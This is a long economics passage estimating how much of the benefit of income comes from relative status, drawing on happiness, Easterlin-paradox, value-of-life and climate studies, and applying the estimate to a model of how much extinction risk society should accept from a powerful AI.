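Luttmer used smaller areas, with about 150,000 people each, and a survey of some 10,000 Americans who were interviewed in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. Respondents rated their happiness from 1 to 7. In the simplest version of the equation, both a and b are 0.20, so α is 1 and shared growth would add nothing.

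That estimate is too high, because surveys measure household income badly. People misremember their income, and the year they report may be unusual. These errors make own income look less important than it is. If the true a were 0.40 and measurement error halved it, a true α of 0.5 would look like an α of 1. To reduce the problem, Luttmer predicted each household's income from national pay in its members' industries and occupations. The estimated effect of own income tripled from the main version of the equation, and α fell to about 0.8, with a margin of error that includes 1.

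Luttmer also looked for reasons why the link between richer neighbours and unhappiness might be spurious:

- Local conditions could affect both incomes and happiness. Luttmer therefore predicted local earnings from each area's mix of jobs and from national pay trends, which filters out local shocks. Comparing people only with others in the same state and year gave much the same result.
- Unhappy people might move to rich areas. When Luttmer followed the same individuals over time, the effect stayed about the same size, but it was only weakly significant. Among people who had not moved, the estimate was too imprecise to be useful.
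- People in rich areas might set a higher bar for calling themselves happy. Luttmer repeated the analysis with more concrete questions, such as how often people worried about money or argued with their spouse, and concluded that a shifting standard did not explain the result.
- Neighbours' earnings might stand in for local prices. A version designed to remove this influence gave a smaller effect, which was still statistically significant.

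The effect shrank in the last test, which suggests that an α of 0.8 could partly reflect the higher cost of living near rich people rather than status. Other patterns fit status comparison better. Homeowners and renters reacted alike, although rising house prices should hurt renters more. The effect was stronger for people who spent time with their neighbours, and it came almost entirely from neighbours with the same level of education.

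Ada Ferrer-i-Carbonell's *Income and Well-Being* (2005) compared people in Germany with others of similar age and education in the same part of the country. This group's income mattered about as much to a person's well-being as their own income did, which again implies an α close to 1.

Other studies have found the opposite sign. Clark, Kristensen and Westergård-Nielsen (2009), in *Economic Satisfaction and Income Rank in Small Neighbourhoods*, used a panel of Danes and found that people were more satisfied with their finances when their close neighbours were richer, although they also liked to rank high among them. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham, 2018) found that in the United States, wellbeing was higher where local neighbours were richer but lower where people in the wider region were. Rich people nearby bring good schools,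 safe streets and useful contacts, and these may outweigh the loss of status. The regression would then show a small or negative b even if people do compare themselves with their neighbours.

Estimates of the positional share also depend on the comparison group. *Relative Income and Subjective Well-being* calculated Americans' relative income in several ways. The effect of relative income on well-being was smallest when people were compared with others in the same place, and larger when they were compared with others who had similar personal characteristics. It was largest when their income was compared with what a machine-learning model predicted someone like them would earn. This last measure may capture something besides status, since earning less than one's qualifications would predict is disappointing even if nobody else knows. The happiness studies therefore support a wide range for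 α, partly because researchers choose different comparison groups.

### Income rankings in Norway and Finland

The effect of neighbours' incomes is hard to isolate in an ordinary survey, because people with rich neighbours also differ from other people in many other ways. A sudden change in what people know about each other's incomes allows a cleaner test.

In 2001, Norway's public tax records, which had been inconvenient to consult, became easy to search online, and anyone could look up the income of a neighbour or colleague. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the happiness gap between richer and poorer Norwegians then grew by 29 percent and the life satisfaction gap by 21 percent. The effect was concentrated among people with better internet access, and Germany, which did not publish incomes in this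 way, had no similar change.

The websites did not improve anyone's living conditions, so the added gap must come from people's awareness of where they and others stood. If the happiness gap before the change is set at 100, it was 129 afterward, so at least 29 of the 129 points, or roughly 22 percent, came from comparison. For life satisfaction, the same calculation gives 17 percent. These are minimum values for Norway after 2001, because Norwegians surely compared themselves with others before the records went online. Comparison might account for less in a country where it is harder to find out what others earn.

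Part of the added gap may have come from other people's behaviour, for example if richer Norwegians began to receive more respect. That benefit is also positional, since not everyone can be richer than the people looking them up.

*Which Reference Groups Matter and How?* (Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment in Finland to test which comparisons people care about. In 2021, the researchers invited 20,000 people aged 35 to 45, and about 6,600 took part. Participants guessed how their disposable income ranked among all Finnish adults, and among people of the same age, education, occupation and municipality. The researchers then randomly assigned most of them to be told their true rank in one of these groups, and a control group to be told no rank.

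Ninety percent of people underestimated their national rank, and the average guess across the sample was 22 percentage points too low. Among people told their rank within their level of education, satisfaction with income rose by about 0.10 standard deviations for every 10 points by which their actual rank exceeded their guess. The increase was 0.08 for rank among people of the same age and 0.07 for rank within the same occupation or municipality. Telling people their national rank had no detectable effect.

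Life satisfaction responded less than satisfaction with income. The effects in the separate groups were mostly too small to distinguish from zero, though the effect was significant when all the groups were analysed together. People tend to compare themselves with others when asked how satisfied they are with their income, so the larger effect on that answer is unsurprising. The effect on life satisfaction is more relevant to a model of welfare, but it is weaker and less certain.

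People who learned that they ranked lower in their occupation than they had thought went on to earn more that year, according to the official income register. When other participants could choose which rank to see, they most often chose their rank within their occupation and seldom chose their rank in the whole country.

The experiment changed what people knew about their rank but not their income, so it measured only the effect of status and does not give a value for α. Calculating α would also require measuring the effect of extra income on the same people, on the same scale.

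The choice of comparison group helps explain why studies disagree. Xu and colleagues point out that if people compare themselves with coworkers and former classmates, a study that uses only the national average will tend to find too small an effect. The status gains from national growth still cancel out, because growth raises the incomes of those coworkers and classmates too.

Mageli and colleagues expected people to care most about keeping up with friends and coworkers, but in their survey significantly more people gave positional answers when the comparison was with an anonymous member of society. Perhaps people enjoy being ahead of strangers but feel awkward about wanting to be ahead of friends. The Finnish participants' reactions to real news about their own incomes are better evidence, because they did not have to express any such wish.

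### Does national happiness rise with growth?

If α were close to 1, decades of growth should have done almost nothing for average happiness. Richard Easterlin argued in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974) that this had happened. Within a country, richer people were happier than poorer people, but average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen as the country got richer after the Second World War. Comparison explains both facts, since having a higher income than others puts a person ahead, but growth that raises everyone's income does not. Economists call this pattern the Easterlin paradox.

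*Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), by Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, disputed the facts using many more countries and surveys. It found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, by about as much as the differences between rich and poor people within a country would predict. Countries that grew also tended to become happier. After accounting for changes in the wording of Japan's survey questions, Stevenson and Wolfers found that satisfaction had risen there too, although Japan had been a famous case of growth without greater happiness. They accepted that the United States had not become happier.

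Each side's results imply a value for α. If growth raises happiness as much as an equal difference in income does between two people in the same country, α is close to 0. If it raises happiness half as much, α is 0.5, and if it has no effect, α is 1. Stevenson and Wolfers concluded that absolute income clearly matters and that comparison with other people's incomes has a more limited role.

Easterlin replied that his critics were confusing recessions and recoveries with long-term growth. People become less happy when the economy shrinks and happier when it recovers, so income and happiness are linked over short periods. *The Happiness–Income Paradox Revisited* (Easterlin and colleagues, 2010) found no significant link over the long term across 37 countries. Income per person had doubled in less than 20 years in China, South Korea and Chile, but surveys there showed no matching rise in happiness.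 Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor defended the same position in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2022).

A more recent challenge comes from *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2025), in which Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik argue that people reinterpret the scale on which they rate their lives as the world around them changes. Someone who gave their life a 7 in 1960 and someone who gives theirs a 7 today may have very different lives in mind. Old American surveys also asked people to rate how their lives had been some years earlier, and Prati and Senik used these answers to estimate how the scale had shifted. After correcting for the shift, they find that Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s.

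If they are right, flat happiness scores are poor evidence for an α near 1. But their correction depends on people remembering their past fairly accurately. Someone who believes life generally improves might remember the past as worse than it was, and the correction would then show progress that nobody felt.

Neither side's data can determine α precisely. Suppose that doubling one person's income raises their life satisfaction by 0.24 standard deviations, in line with the gradients Stevenson and Wolfers report. At 2 percent growth, incomes take 35 years to double. Over that period, average satisfaction would rise by 0.24 standard deviations if α were 0, by 0.14 if α were 0.4 and by 0.05 if α were 0.8. Changes in unemployment, family life, trust or survey wording could easily shift the average by as much.

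The comparisons are biased in both directions. Richer countries also tend to have better healthcare and more reliable governments, which make people happier whatever they consume, and this pushes the estimated α down. Within a country, being cheerful and healthy may help people earn more, which makes private income look more valuable than it is and pushes the estimated α up. Perhaps the evidence is most useful for excluding the extremes. An α of 1 is hard to reconcile with how much more satisfied people in rich countries are, and the flat American record fits poorly with an α of 0.

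### Why the effect of inequality does not reveal α

In *No Meta-Analytical Effect of Economic Inequality on Well-Being or Mental Health* (2025), Nicolas Sommet and colleagues combined 168 studies with more than 11 million participants and found that, on average, people in more unequal places did not report lower well-being. The studies measured how widely incomes were spread, while α concerns what happens when the average income changes, so this result does not show that people care little about relative income.

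Suppose inequality rises among three neighbours, so that their consumption goes from 80, 100 and 120 to 60, 100 and 140. The average is still 100. The middle neighbour's consumption hasn't changed either, so their position relative to the average is the same whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. The other two neighbours' consumption has changed, but studies of inequality usually control for a person's own income, which removes most of that effect. The result of such a study would be the same whether α were 0 or 0.9.

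Suppose instead that all three double their consumption. The average also doubles, and how much better off they feel depends heavily on α. A study of inequality cannot detect this, because inequality measured by ratios stays the same.

If most people compared their lives with those of the richest people nearby, a wider spread of incomes should make them less happy even when the average income stays the same. The lack of an average effect counts against a strong version of that idea. It may still hold for some people, since Sommet and colleagues found a link between inequality and worse mental health in low-income samples.

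### A defensible range

A reasonable range for α is 0.2 to 0.6, with 0.4 as a working value. The range is a judgment, because the methods measure different things and an average of their results would seem more precise than it is. The lower end is close to the minimum implied by the Norwegian tax records and to the German survey's estimate for the typical respondent. The middle is near the averages from the student surveys and the estimate based on American states. The upper end gives some weight to the higher values from Luttmer and Ferrer-i-Carbonell, reduced to account for poorly measured incomes and local prices. Within this range, a small gain that everyone shares is worth 40 to 80 percent as much to each person as the same gain received alone.

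α could still be close to zero. Stevenson and Wolfers's results point that way, and so do the studies in which richer neighbours make people more satisfied. The hypothetical choices may exaggerate comparison, because they put other people's incomes on the page next to one's own and ask about little else. In Finland, news about rank affected how people felt about their income much more than how they felt about their lives. If status affects only the first, it matters less for welfare than the surveys of income satisfaction suggest.

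There are also good reasons to think the share could be above one half. The highest estimates come from studies of how people feel rather than what they choose in a questionnaire. People may underestimate how quickly their neighbours' standard of living becomes their own benchmark. Researchers also rarely know whom people compare themselves with. If a nurse compares herself with other nurses but the regression compares her with everyone in her state, it will miss much of the effect.

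## The corrected rule for how much risk to accept

In Jones's first model, society runs a powerful AI until the value of a year of life, v(c), rises to g/δ, where g is the yearly growth that AI brings and δ is the yearly probability of extinction. Jones left relative consumption out of the model, so the corrected figures below are this report's calculations.

### Deriving the rule

Let U be the utility of a year of life, which now depends on a person's own consumption, c, and on average consumption. Let m be the extra utility a person gets from one more unit of consumption when nobody else's consumption changes. When everyone else gets one more unit too, the person loses the part of m that came from being ahead, which is α × m.

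Suppose the AI runs for one more year.

1. Each person's consumption rises by g × c, which would be worth g × c × m if it happened to that person alone.
2. Average consumption rises by the same amount, which costs each person α × g × c × m.
3. Each person therefore gains (1 − α) × g × c × m.
4. With probability δ everyone dies and loses U, so the expected loss is δ × U.

Dividing the gain and the loss by m × c converts both into years of consumption. The gain becomes (1 − α)g and the loss becomes δ × v(c), where v(c) = U/(m × c). Society should stop when the two are equal:

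v(c) = (1 − α)g/δ.

The v in this formula has to come from private choices, because a v already adjusted for status would apply the correction twice.

The correction affects the decision in the same way as cutting AI's growth rate from g to (1 − α)g. If α is 0.4, we should treat an AI that delivers 10 percent growth as Jones's original model would treat one that delivers 6 percent. The match is exact when people compare themselves with others by ratios, and both AIs should then run for the same number of years. People still get richer at 10 percent a year, but each year of growth improves their lives only as much as 6 percent growth would if nobody cared about status.

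### When AI should not run at all

AI is worth starting only if the first year's gain exceeds the first year's expected loss. That requires α to be below

1 − vδ/g,

where v is today's value. With v = 6, growth of 10 percent and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the threshold is 0.4. The first year of AI would then bring a gain of 0.06 years of consumption and an expected loss of 0.06. If α is any higher, the AI should stay off.

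As in the original model, the curvature γ does not affect whether to start. The threshold depends heavily on the yearly risk and on v. The table shows the α at which a 10 percent growth rate stops being worth the risk, for Jones's original v and for the lower value implied by newer consumption figures.

| Yearly extinction risk | Threshold α if v = 6 | Threshold α if v = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
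| 1% | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 1.5% | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 2% | Never worth starting | 0.10 |

*This reference's own calculation.*

The threshold in Jones's main case equals 0.4, the working value for α, by coincidence. Jones made up the 1 percent risk for illustration, and with v = 4.5, an AI with the same growth and risk would be worth running at α = 0.4. The formula is more useful than any single number it gives, because it shows how large the status share must be to change the decision.

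### How much risk remains acceptable

If AI is worth starting, the next question is how long to run it. Status affects the answer twice. It lowers the level that v has to reach, from 10 to 10(1 − α) in Jones's main case. It also makes v rise more slowly, because shared growth does less to make life better. With logarithmic utility, and today's consumption set at 1,

v(c) = 6 + (1 − α) ln c.

Setting this equal to 10(1 − α) gives the level of consumption at which to stop, c*:

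ln c* = 10 − 6/(1 − α).

At 10 percent growth, the AI runs for ln c* / 0.10 years. If α is 0.2, for example, ln c* is 10 − 7.5 = 2.5, so the AI runs for 25 years. The extinction risk over that time is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 percent. The difference and ratio comparisons lead to the same formula with logarithmic utility but to different ones with γ = 2, so the table gives both for that case.

| α | Years of AI (log) | Consumption at the end (log) | Total risk (log) | Total risk (γ = 2, ratio) | Total risk (γ = 2, difference) |
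|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.1 | 33 | 28 times | 28% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 12 times | 22% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 4 times | 13% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.4 | 0 | Today's level | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*This reference's own calculation from Jones's model, with 10 percent growth, a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent and v = 6 today.*

In the last column, 2 is the curvature for gains that everyone shares. Under the difference comparison, people with an α of 0.2 would then have a curvature of 2.5 in their private choices. If 2 is instead the private curvature, the shared curvature is only 1.6, the acceptable risk at α = 0.2 is 3.9 percent, and most of the fall from 4.4 percent disappears. The acceptable risk therefore depends on whether the estimate of γ comes from private gambles or shared ones.

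A modest α has a large effect because the original gain was not much larger than the expected loss. Without status, the first year of AI brings a gain of 0.10 and an expected loss of 0.06, for a net benefit of 0.04. An α of 0.2 removes a fifth of the gain, or 0.02, which is half of the net benefit. Each further increase in α also has a larger effect as α approaches the threshold. With logarithmic utility, going from 0 to 0.1 lowers the acceptable risk by about 5 percentage points, while going from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers it by 13.

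Values of α within the plausible range, 0.2 to 0.6, therefore lead to very different policies. A planner with logarithmic utility would accept a 22 percent chance of extinction if α is 0.2, but none if α is 0.4 or higher.

Getting α wrong affects welfare less than one might expect from these figures, at least when α is small. Suppose a planner ignores status and runs the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. The planner calculates that this raises expected welfare by 12 percent compared with never using AI. If α is really 0.2, the gain is 3 percent, slightly less than the 4 percent from stopping at the right time. If α is 0.4, expected welfare falls by 6 percent.

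When AI is safer or brings faster growth, the original decision is less close and discounting status matters less. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.5 percent, so that g/δ is 20. With α = 0.4, the first year's gain of 0.06 is still twice the expected loss of 0.03. Discounting status lowers the acceptable total risk from 50 to 39 percent under logarithmic utility. With γ = 2, it lowers that risk from 5.3 to 5.0 percent under the ratio comparison and to 3.2 percent under the difference comparison.

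For very safe AI, subtracting status can lengthen the run. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, γ is 2 and people compare by ratios, the AI should run for 27 years when α is 0 and for 36 years when α is 0.4. The acceptable total risk rises from 2.6 to 3.5 percent. After 27 years without status, people are so near the ceiling on utility that more growth isn't worth even this small risk. Status makes shared growth raise utility more slowly, so they would still have more to gain. For α = 0.4, the run is longer than without status once g/δ is above about 22. An α above zero always makes it harder to justify starting the AI, even when it lengthens the run.

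### Why the correction does not apply to saving

Status need not distort every decision about growth. Arrow and Dasgupta (2009), in *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure*, showed that it can leave saving undistorted. They modelled identical households that live forever and choose how much to consume and save. Each household cares about its own consumption and about how it compares with the average.

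A household that spends more today gets ahead of others now but saves less, so it falls behind later. A household that looks ahead takes both effects into account. Arrow and Dasgupta proved that the households' choices match the best plan for society if and only if α, the harm from other people's consumption as a fraction of the benefit from one's own, stays constant as consumption changes.

Suppose a country can spend some money now or invest it. The private value of spending it now is 100, and the private value of the later consumption is 120. If α is 0.4, the social values are 60 and 72, so investing is still 20 percent better.

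Now suppose the country can have the same 100 of consumption only by accepting a danger to everyone's life equivalent to a loss of 80. If we ignore status, the gain exceeds the loss. Subtracting status reduces the gain to 60, so the danger is no longer worth accepting.

The result may also explain why studies of spending find little sign of status effects. Arrow and Dasgupta cite a study of a Dutch lottery in which winners spent more but their neighbours' spending hardly changed.

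If α changes over time, status affects saving too. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner give a formula for the difference between the rate at which society should discount future consumption and the rate individuals would use. If α rose from 0.3 to 0.4 over 30 years, society's annual rate would be about half a percentage point higher than the individual rate, because more of the later consumption would go to status.

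Arrow and Dasgupta's second model comes closer to the decision about AI. People in this model also choose how much to work, and they compare their consumption, but not their leisure, with other people's. In the long run they work and consume more than is best for them. As in Frank's account of houses and vacations, the distortion disappears if people compare consumption and leisure equally strongly. If they compare leisure more strongly, they work too little.

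The premise behind the corrected rule comes from replacing leisure with survival. Status weakens the case for risky growth only if people care more about relative consumption than about relative safety.

### Is survival positional?

Being safe is clearly good whatever happens to other people, and one person avoiding a fatal accident doesn't shorten anyone else's life. Still, people might value safety partly because they are safer than others, or find a danger easier to bear when everyone faces it.

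Let σ (sigma) be the positional share of survival, meaning the fraction of what someone would pay for a lower risk of death that comes from being safer than others. Removing a danger that everyone faces is then worth only 1 − σ of its private value. The highest yearly risk at which AI is worth starting becomes

(1 − α)g / ((1 − σ)v).

With 10 percent growth, v = 6 and α = 0.4, this break-even risk is 1 percent a year if σ is 0. It rises to 1.25 percent if σ is 0.2. If σ equals α, at 0.4, the break-even risk is 1.67 percent, as in Jones's original model, and status no longer affects the decision to start.

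Frank and Sunstein (2001), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position*, argue that safety is much less positional than income. They imagine two workers who can each take a safe job at $300 a week or a risky job at $350. Each values safety at $100 a week. Earning more than the other is worth another $100, and earning less costs $100. Whichever job one worker takes, the other does better by taking the risky one. So both take it and end up with the equivalent of $350 each, when they would have had $400 each if both had taken the safe job.

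In this example, only income is positional. Suppose instead that being safer than the other worker is also worth something, and that being less safe is a loss of the same amount. The workers stay in the trap if that amount is less than $50 a week, but above $50 each prefers the safe job.

Frank and Sunstein concede that relative safety may matter, since a workplace danger may seem more acceptable where similar dangers are common. They argue that it matters less than relative income, partly because people can rarely see how safe others are. This reason is stronger for jobs than for extinction, because everyone knows that they share the danger of extinction with others.

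Surveys, including Solnick and Hemenway's later one, mostly support them. Wouters, van Exel and colleagues asked 143 people in the Netherlands similar questions in *Do people desire to be healthier than other people?* (2013). About 30 percent chose a lower income that put them ahead of others, but only 11 percent made the comparable choice for quality of life.

The results for length of life were less clear. More people chose the positional option when it let them live to 80 than when it let them live to 70. When the question was about the age their child would reach, 31 percent chose it, about as many as for income. The sample was small and came from the researchers' social contacts and a university campus, so these differences between questions deserve less weight than the general pattern.

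Celse and Grolleau (2021), in *Keeping up with the Joneses*, found that most people would prefer everyone to have the same level of health. Positional answers were more common to questions about physical appearance. A wish for equal health could still make σ positive, even though it is not a wish to be ahead, because someone who hates being ill while others are well may find a shared danger less upsetting than a private one.

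Critics of Frank and Sunstein think the size and even the direction of the correction are uncertain. *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position* argues that theory alone cannot settle the direction, because people may also compare their health and safety. It adds that direct evidence shows only a minority behaving as Frank and Sunstein assume. The first objection is correct, which is why the formula includes σ. The second matters less, because α is an average and can be well above zero even if most people care little about status.

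Kniesner and Viscusi (2002), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis*, see no reason to believe that relative position matters much to people's decisions. A revised version of their paper suggests that studies may find small effects because people's comparisons of safety offset their comparisons of income. For the decision to start AI, a full offset would require σ to be as large as α, and the surveys suggest σ is smaller. Small effects on behaviour are also weak evidence that status matters little, for the reason Arrow and Dasgupta give.

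These studies all concern dangers that some people escape. Extinction would also end every family, community and project that people hope will outlast them. That is a reason to consider it worse than the same number of separate deaths, so σ could be negative. If people thought a death in an extinction was 20 percent worse than a separate death, σ would be −0.2. With α = 0.4, the break-even risk would then fall from 1 percent a year to about 0.8 percent.

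## Measuring the value of life without counting status twice

The corrected rule works only with a value of life, v, that comes from private choices. Jones's v of six years of consumption meets this condition because official values of life are based mostly on the wages of people in dangerous jobs.

### What dangerous jobs pay

Economists estimate the value of life by comparing wages in jobs with different yearly risks of a fatal accident, adjusting for age, education, experience and other characteristics. In an example from Frank and Sunstein, workers earning $50,000 accept $1,000 less for a job where that risk is one in a thousand lower. A thousand such workers give up $1 million and can expect one fewer death, so the implied value of a life is $1 million.

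Actual American estimates are much higher. Viscusi's *Pricing Lives* puts the most reliable ones at about $10 million in 2015 dollars, the same amount Jones takes from official practice.

*Risk without reward* (2023) disputes these estimates, calling wage compensation for hazardous work a myth. Workers with few alternatives often end up in jobs that are both dangerous and badly paid, and the equation has to separate this effect from any extra pay for danger. If it doesn't, the $10 million estimate is unreliable whatever the value of α.

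Surveys are the main alternative, but they have problems too. Kniesner (2019), in *Behavioral Economics and the Value of a Statistical Life*, describes how the economist Richard Thaler asked people what they would pay to lower their risk of dying by one in a thousand, and what they would want for accepting an equal increase. They wanted far more to accept the increase than they would pay for the reduction. If people feel the same way about AI, v should be higher for a decision to create a new risk than for one to reduce an existing risk. However, Kniesner and two colleagues found no such gap among workers who changed jobs, whose pay rose when they moved to more dangerous jobs about as much as it fell when they moved to safer ones.

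### One correction that fits in two places

A worker who takes a pay cut for a safer job also falls behind people who kept their higher pay. This would not happen if everyone took the same cut, so wages understate what people would pay for safety if everyone else paid too.

Let m be the utility of one more dollar to someone who gains alone, and L the utility of the rest of that person's life. A worker will give up x dollars to lower the risk of death by p as long as x × m is no more than p × L. The most they will pay per unit of risk, x/p, is L/m, which is the private value of life. When everyone pays, a dollar costs each person only (1 − α)m, so

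shared value of life = private value of life / (1 − α).

With α = 0.4, a private value of $10 million becomes a shared value of $16.7 million, and v rises from 6 to 10.

In the decision to run AI, dividing v by 1 − α is the same correction as multiplying growth g by 1 − α. The corrected rule is to run the AI while (1 − α)g > δv, which is equivalent to g > δv/(1 − α).

Making both changes counts status twice. The table shows the results for Jones's main case (10 percent growth, a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent and v = 6) when α is 0.3.

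| Correction | First year's gain | First year's expected loss | Worth starting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.060 | Yes |
| Multiply growth by 0.7 | 0.070 | 0.060 | Yes |
| Divide v by 0.7 | 0.100 | 0.086 | Yes |
| Both | 0.070 | 0.086 | No |

*This reference's own calculation, in years of consumption.*

Correcting for status twice squares 1 − α, so an α of 0.3 has the effect of an α of 0.51. The α at which the AI is no longer worth starting would then fall from 0.4 to about 0.23.

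This mistake is easy to make, because a published value of life may already include the correction. Suppose a survey asks how much tax everyone should pay for a programme that makes everyone safer, and the answers imply a v of 10. The respondents knew that others would pay too, so they had no loss of status to consider. Jones's original rule, v = g/δ, is then correct, and 10 percent growth justifies a risk of up to 1 percent a year. Also multiplying growth by 0.6 would wrongly lower that limit to 0.6 percent.

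### Raising the official value

By 2001, American agencies had valued a life at anywhere from $1.5 million to $5.8 million. Writing that year, Frank and Sunstein took $4 million as typical and argued that accounting for status should raise that figure to between $4.7 million and $7 million.

The lower figure comes from a Dutch study in which a family needed about 3.3 percent more income to make up for a 10 percent rise in everyone else's. This implies an α of one third. Frank and Sunstein did not apply the full correction, because people who work for the same firm usually share both its level of safety and its effect on pay. A worker who moves to a safer firm falls behind friends and neighbours but not behind the new coworkers. If coworkers make up a fraction k of the reference group, the value of life should rise by a factor of

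(1 − kα) / (1 − α).

Frank and Sunstein assumed that k was one half. With α = 1/3, the factor is 1.25, but they used an approximation, 1.17, which is too low. Their method for the upper figure also gives 1.25 here, so their range should start at $5 million. In a 2000 draft, they had recommended a conservative increase of 25 to 50 percent. With α = 1/3, the exact formula gives 25 percent if coworkers make up half of the reference group and 50 percent if it includes no coworkers.

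The upper figure comes from the pay of research chemists. In Frank's earlier data, an extra dollar of value to the employer raised pay by 70 cents for estate agents, 24 cents for car salespeople and less than 9 cents for chemists. Frank suggested that chemists work closely together and care about their rank in the group, so the best ones accept less than they are worth in return for being at the top, and the others get extra pay for being lower down.

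Frank and Sunstein rounded the chemists' figure up to 10 cents and added 30 cents to allow for other reasons why pay might not follow productivity. They concluded that a chemist would value a $4,000 raise received alone as much as a $10,000 raise for the whole group. That gives α = 0.6 and, if half the reference group is at work, a factor of 1.75.

This is a lot to infer from one occupation. A university might pay its chemists similar salaries to avoid quarrels, or because research grants depend partly on luck. *Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position* also objects that, on these numbers, a chemist would give up $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to stop colleagues from getting the same raise. Some people would instead pay to raise their colleagues' salaries. The objection is a good reason to doubt the $7 million figure, but a weaker reason to doubt the $5 million figure, which requires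 an α of only one third.

The point about coworkers also makes the correction to the rule for AI smaller. If α is 0.4 and coworkers are half of the reference group, Jones's $10 million value of life should rise to $13.3 million instead of $16.7 million. The break-even risk at 10 percent growth is then 1.25 percent a year instead of 1 percent. The right figure may lie between the two, because people also compare themselves with others in their occupation who work elsewhere.

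### What a test of wage rank can show

Kniesner and Viscusi advised regulators not to change the official values of life. The revised version of their reply gives several practical reasons. Researchers cannot tell from wage data whom people compare themselves with. Careful studies already include an optimistic case with a higher value of life than Frank and Sunstein proposed. Nearly doubling the value would also change the verdict on few regulations.

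The last of these reasons does not carry over to AI. An ordinary safety rule may cost so much or so little per life saved that doubling the value of life makes no difference. In Jones's model, doubling v from 6 to 12 halves the break-even risk, from about 1.7 to 0.8 percent a year, and the illustrative risk of 1 percent falls between those two risk levels.

Viscusi and Kniesner (2005), in *Value of a Statistical Life*, then tested Frank and Sunstein's argument with wage data. If people care about rank, a worker whose rank stayed the same should be willing to give up more pay for safety. To hold rank constant, they added each worker's wage rank within the state, or among workers of the same sex in the state, to the usual wage equation. The estimated value of life fell by 25 to 33 percent, although the argument seemed to predict a rise.

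A worker's rank depends on the worker's wage. Two workers with the same rank in the same state earn the same amount, so there is no difference in pay for danger to explain. Comparing workers of similar rank therefore hides some of the extra pay for danger. This should lower the estimated value of life even if nobody cares about status, unless the estimation accounts for rank's dependence on the wage.

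Taken literally, the result that people would pay 25 to 33 percent less for safety when everyone paid also implies that α is between about −0.3 and −0.5. That would mean people gain a great deal when others get richer, which conflicts with most of the evidence on income comparisons.

Frank and Sunstein accepted the wage estimates as a measure of what people would pay individually. They claimed that people would pay more if they paid together, and wages that workers accept individually cannot show whether that is true. A better test would compare a worker who gives up pay alone with one who gives up the same pay when everyone else does too.

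The test does show that the private value of life depends on which other variables the equation includes. Kniesner reports that adding a measure of planned consumption raised the estimate by as much as 20 percent. He also doubts that an extra $1,000 from an unglamorous, dangerous job brings much status. But pay from such a job can still buy a newer car or a bigger house, which the neighbours can see.

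### A precedent from climate policy

The closest precedent for the AI calculation is *Positional goods, climate change and the social returns to investment* (Davis and Skott, 2011). The paper weighs consumption, which people value partly for status, against an environment that everyone shares. In its two-period model, identical people can each consume, invest in ordinary capital or pay for climate protection. Ordinary investment raises the investor's later consumption but damages the environment for everyone.

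People acting individually pay nothing for climate protection, because each would gain almost nothing from their own contribution. In the standard cases, they also save the same amount whatever α is, as in Arrow and Dasgupta's first model. Davis and Skott conclude that behaviour cannot reveal α, even in principle. A model with a utility function fitted to behaviour therefore leaves out the effect of status on welfare. They note that wages for risky jobs have the same problem.

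Status matters once a planner takes the environment into account. It makes the extra consumption from ordinary investment less valuable to society, but doesn't make environmental damage any less harmful. Giving up consumption to protect the climate also reduces welfare less, because people give it up together. A planner who ignores status will therefore invest too much in ordinary capital and too little in protecting the climate.

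In the simplest version of the model, people compare consumption by differences, and a better environment is a perfect substitute for consumption. The best plan then satisfies

return on climate protection = (1 − α) × return on ordinary investment − environmental damage.

Davis and Skott give a 50-year example. At 6 percent a year, $1 of ordinary investment grows to about $20.10. They assume that environmental damage lowers the return to 5 percent, which would yield $12.20, so the damage costs $7.90. If α is 0.5, the $20.10 is worth only about $10.00 to society, and subtracting the damage leaves $2.10. Climate protection is therefore worthwhile if $1 spent on it produces at least $2.10 of environmental benefit after 50 years, a return of 1.5 percent a year. That is almost the same as the 1.4 percent implied by the *Stern Review*, a 2007 report on climate economics that was heavily criticized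 for its low discount rate. Stern reached that rate by arguing that future generations should count nearly as much as the present one.

The 1.5 percent is very sensitive to α, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figure. With the same assumptions, the required return is 4.2 percent if α is 0.2 and 2.8 percent if α is 0.4. If α is 0.6, it is about −4 percent, because the status deduction and the damage together cancel almost all of the $20.10.

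Here too, an agency could correct for status twice, by combining the 1.5 percent with what people would pay for the environment together. The 1.5 percent applies when the agency values the environment at what people would pay for it individually. If α is 0.5, using what they would pay together doubles the value of every environmental benefit and loss, and the same policy then corresponds to a required return of 2.9 percent.

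### Paying alone and paying together

Davis and Skott also tested whether people will pay more if others pay too. In March 2011, they surveyed 496 students in introductory economics classes at the University of Massachusetts. The students read that a quarter of animal species might be extinct by 2100 but that policy could save them. Each student then answered one of three questions:

- How much of your current and future income would you give up to prevent these extinctions?
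- If all incomes fell by the same percentage, how much should we be willing to give up?
- If everyone's income grew more slowly by the same amount, how large a reduction in growth should we accept?

On average, students would give up 4.5 percent of their income if they paid alone and 5.7 percent if everyone paid. They would accept a reduction in growth equivalent, on average, to losing 10.8 percent of income.

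If status explains the whole difference between 4.5 and 5.7, α is about 0.22, near the bottom of the plausible range. This estimate is rough because students chose from broad intervals, such as 5 to 10 percent, and everyone in the same discussion section got the same question. With so few sections, differences between them could account for some of the gap.

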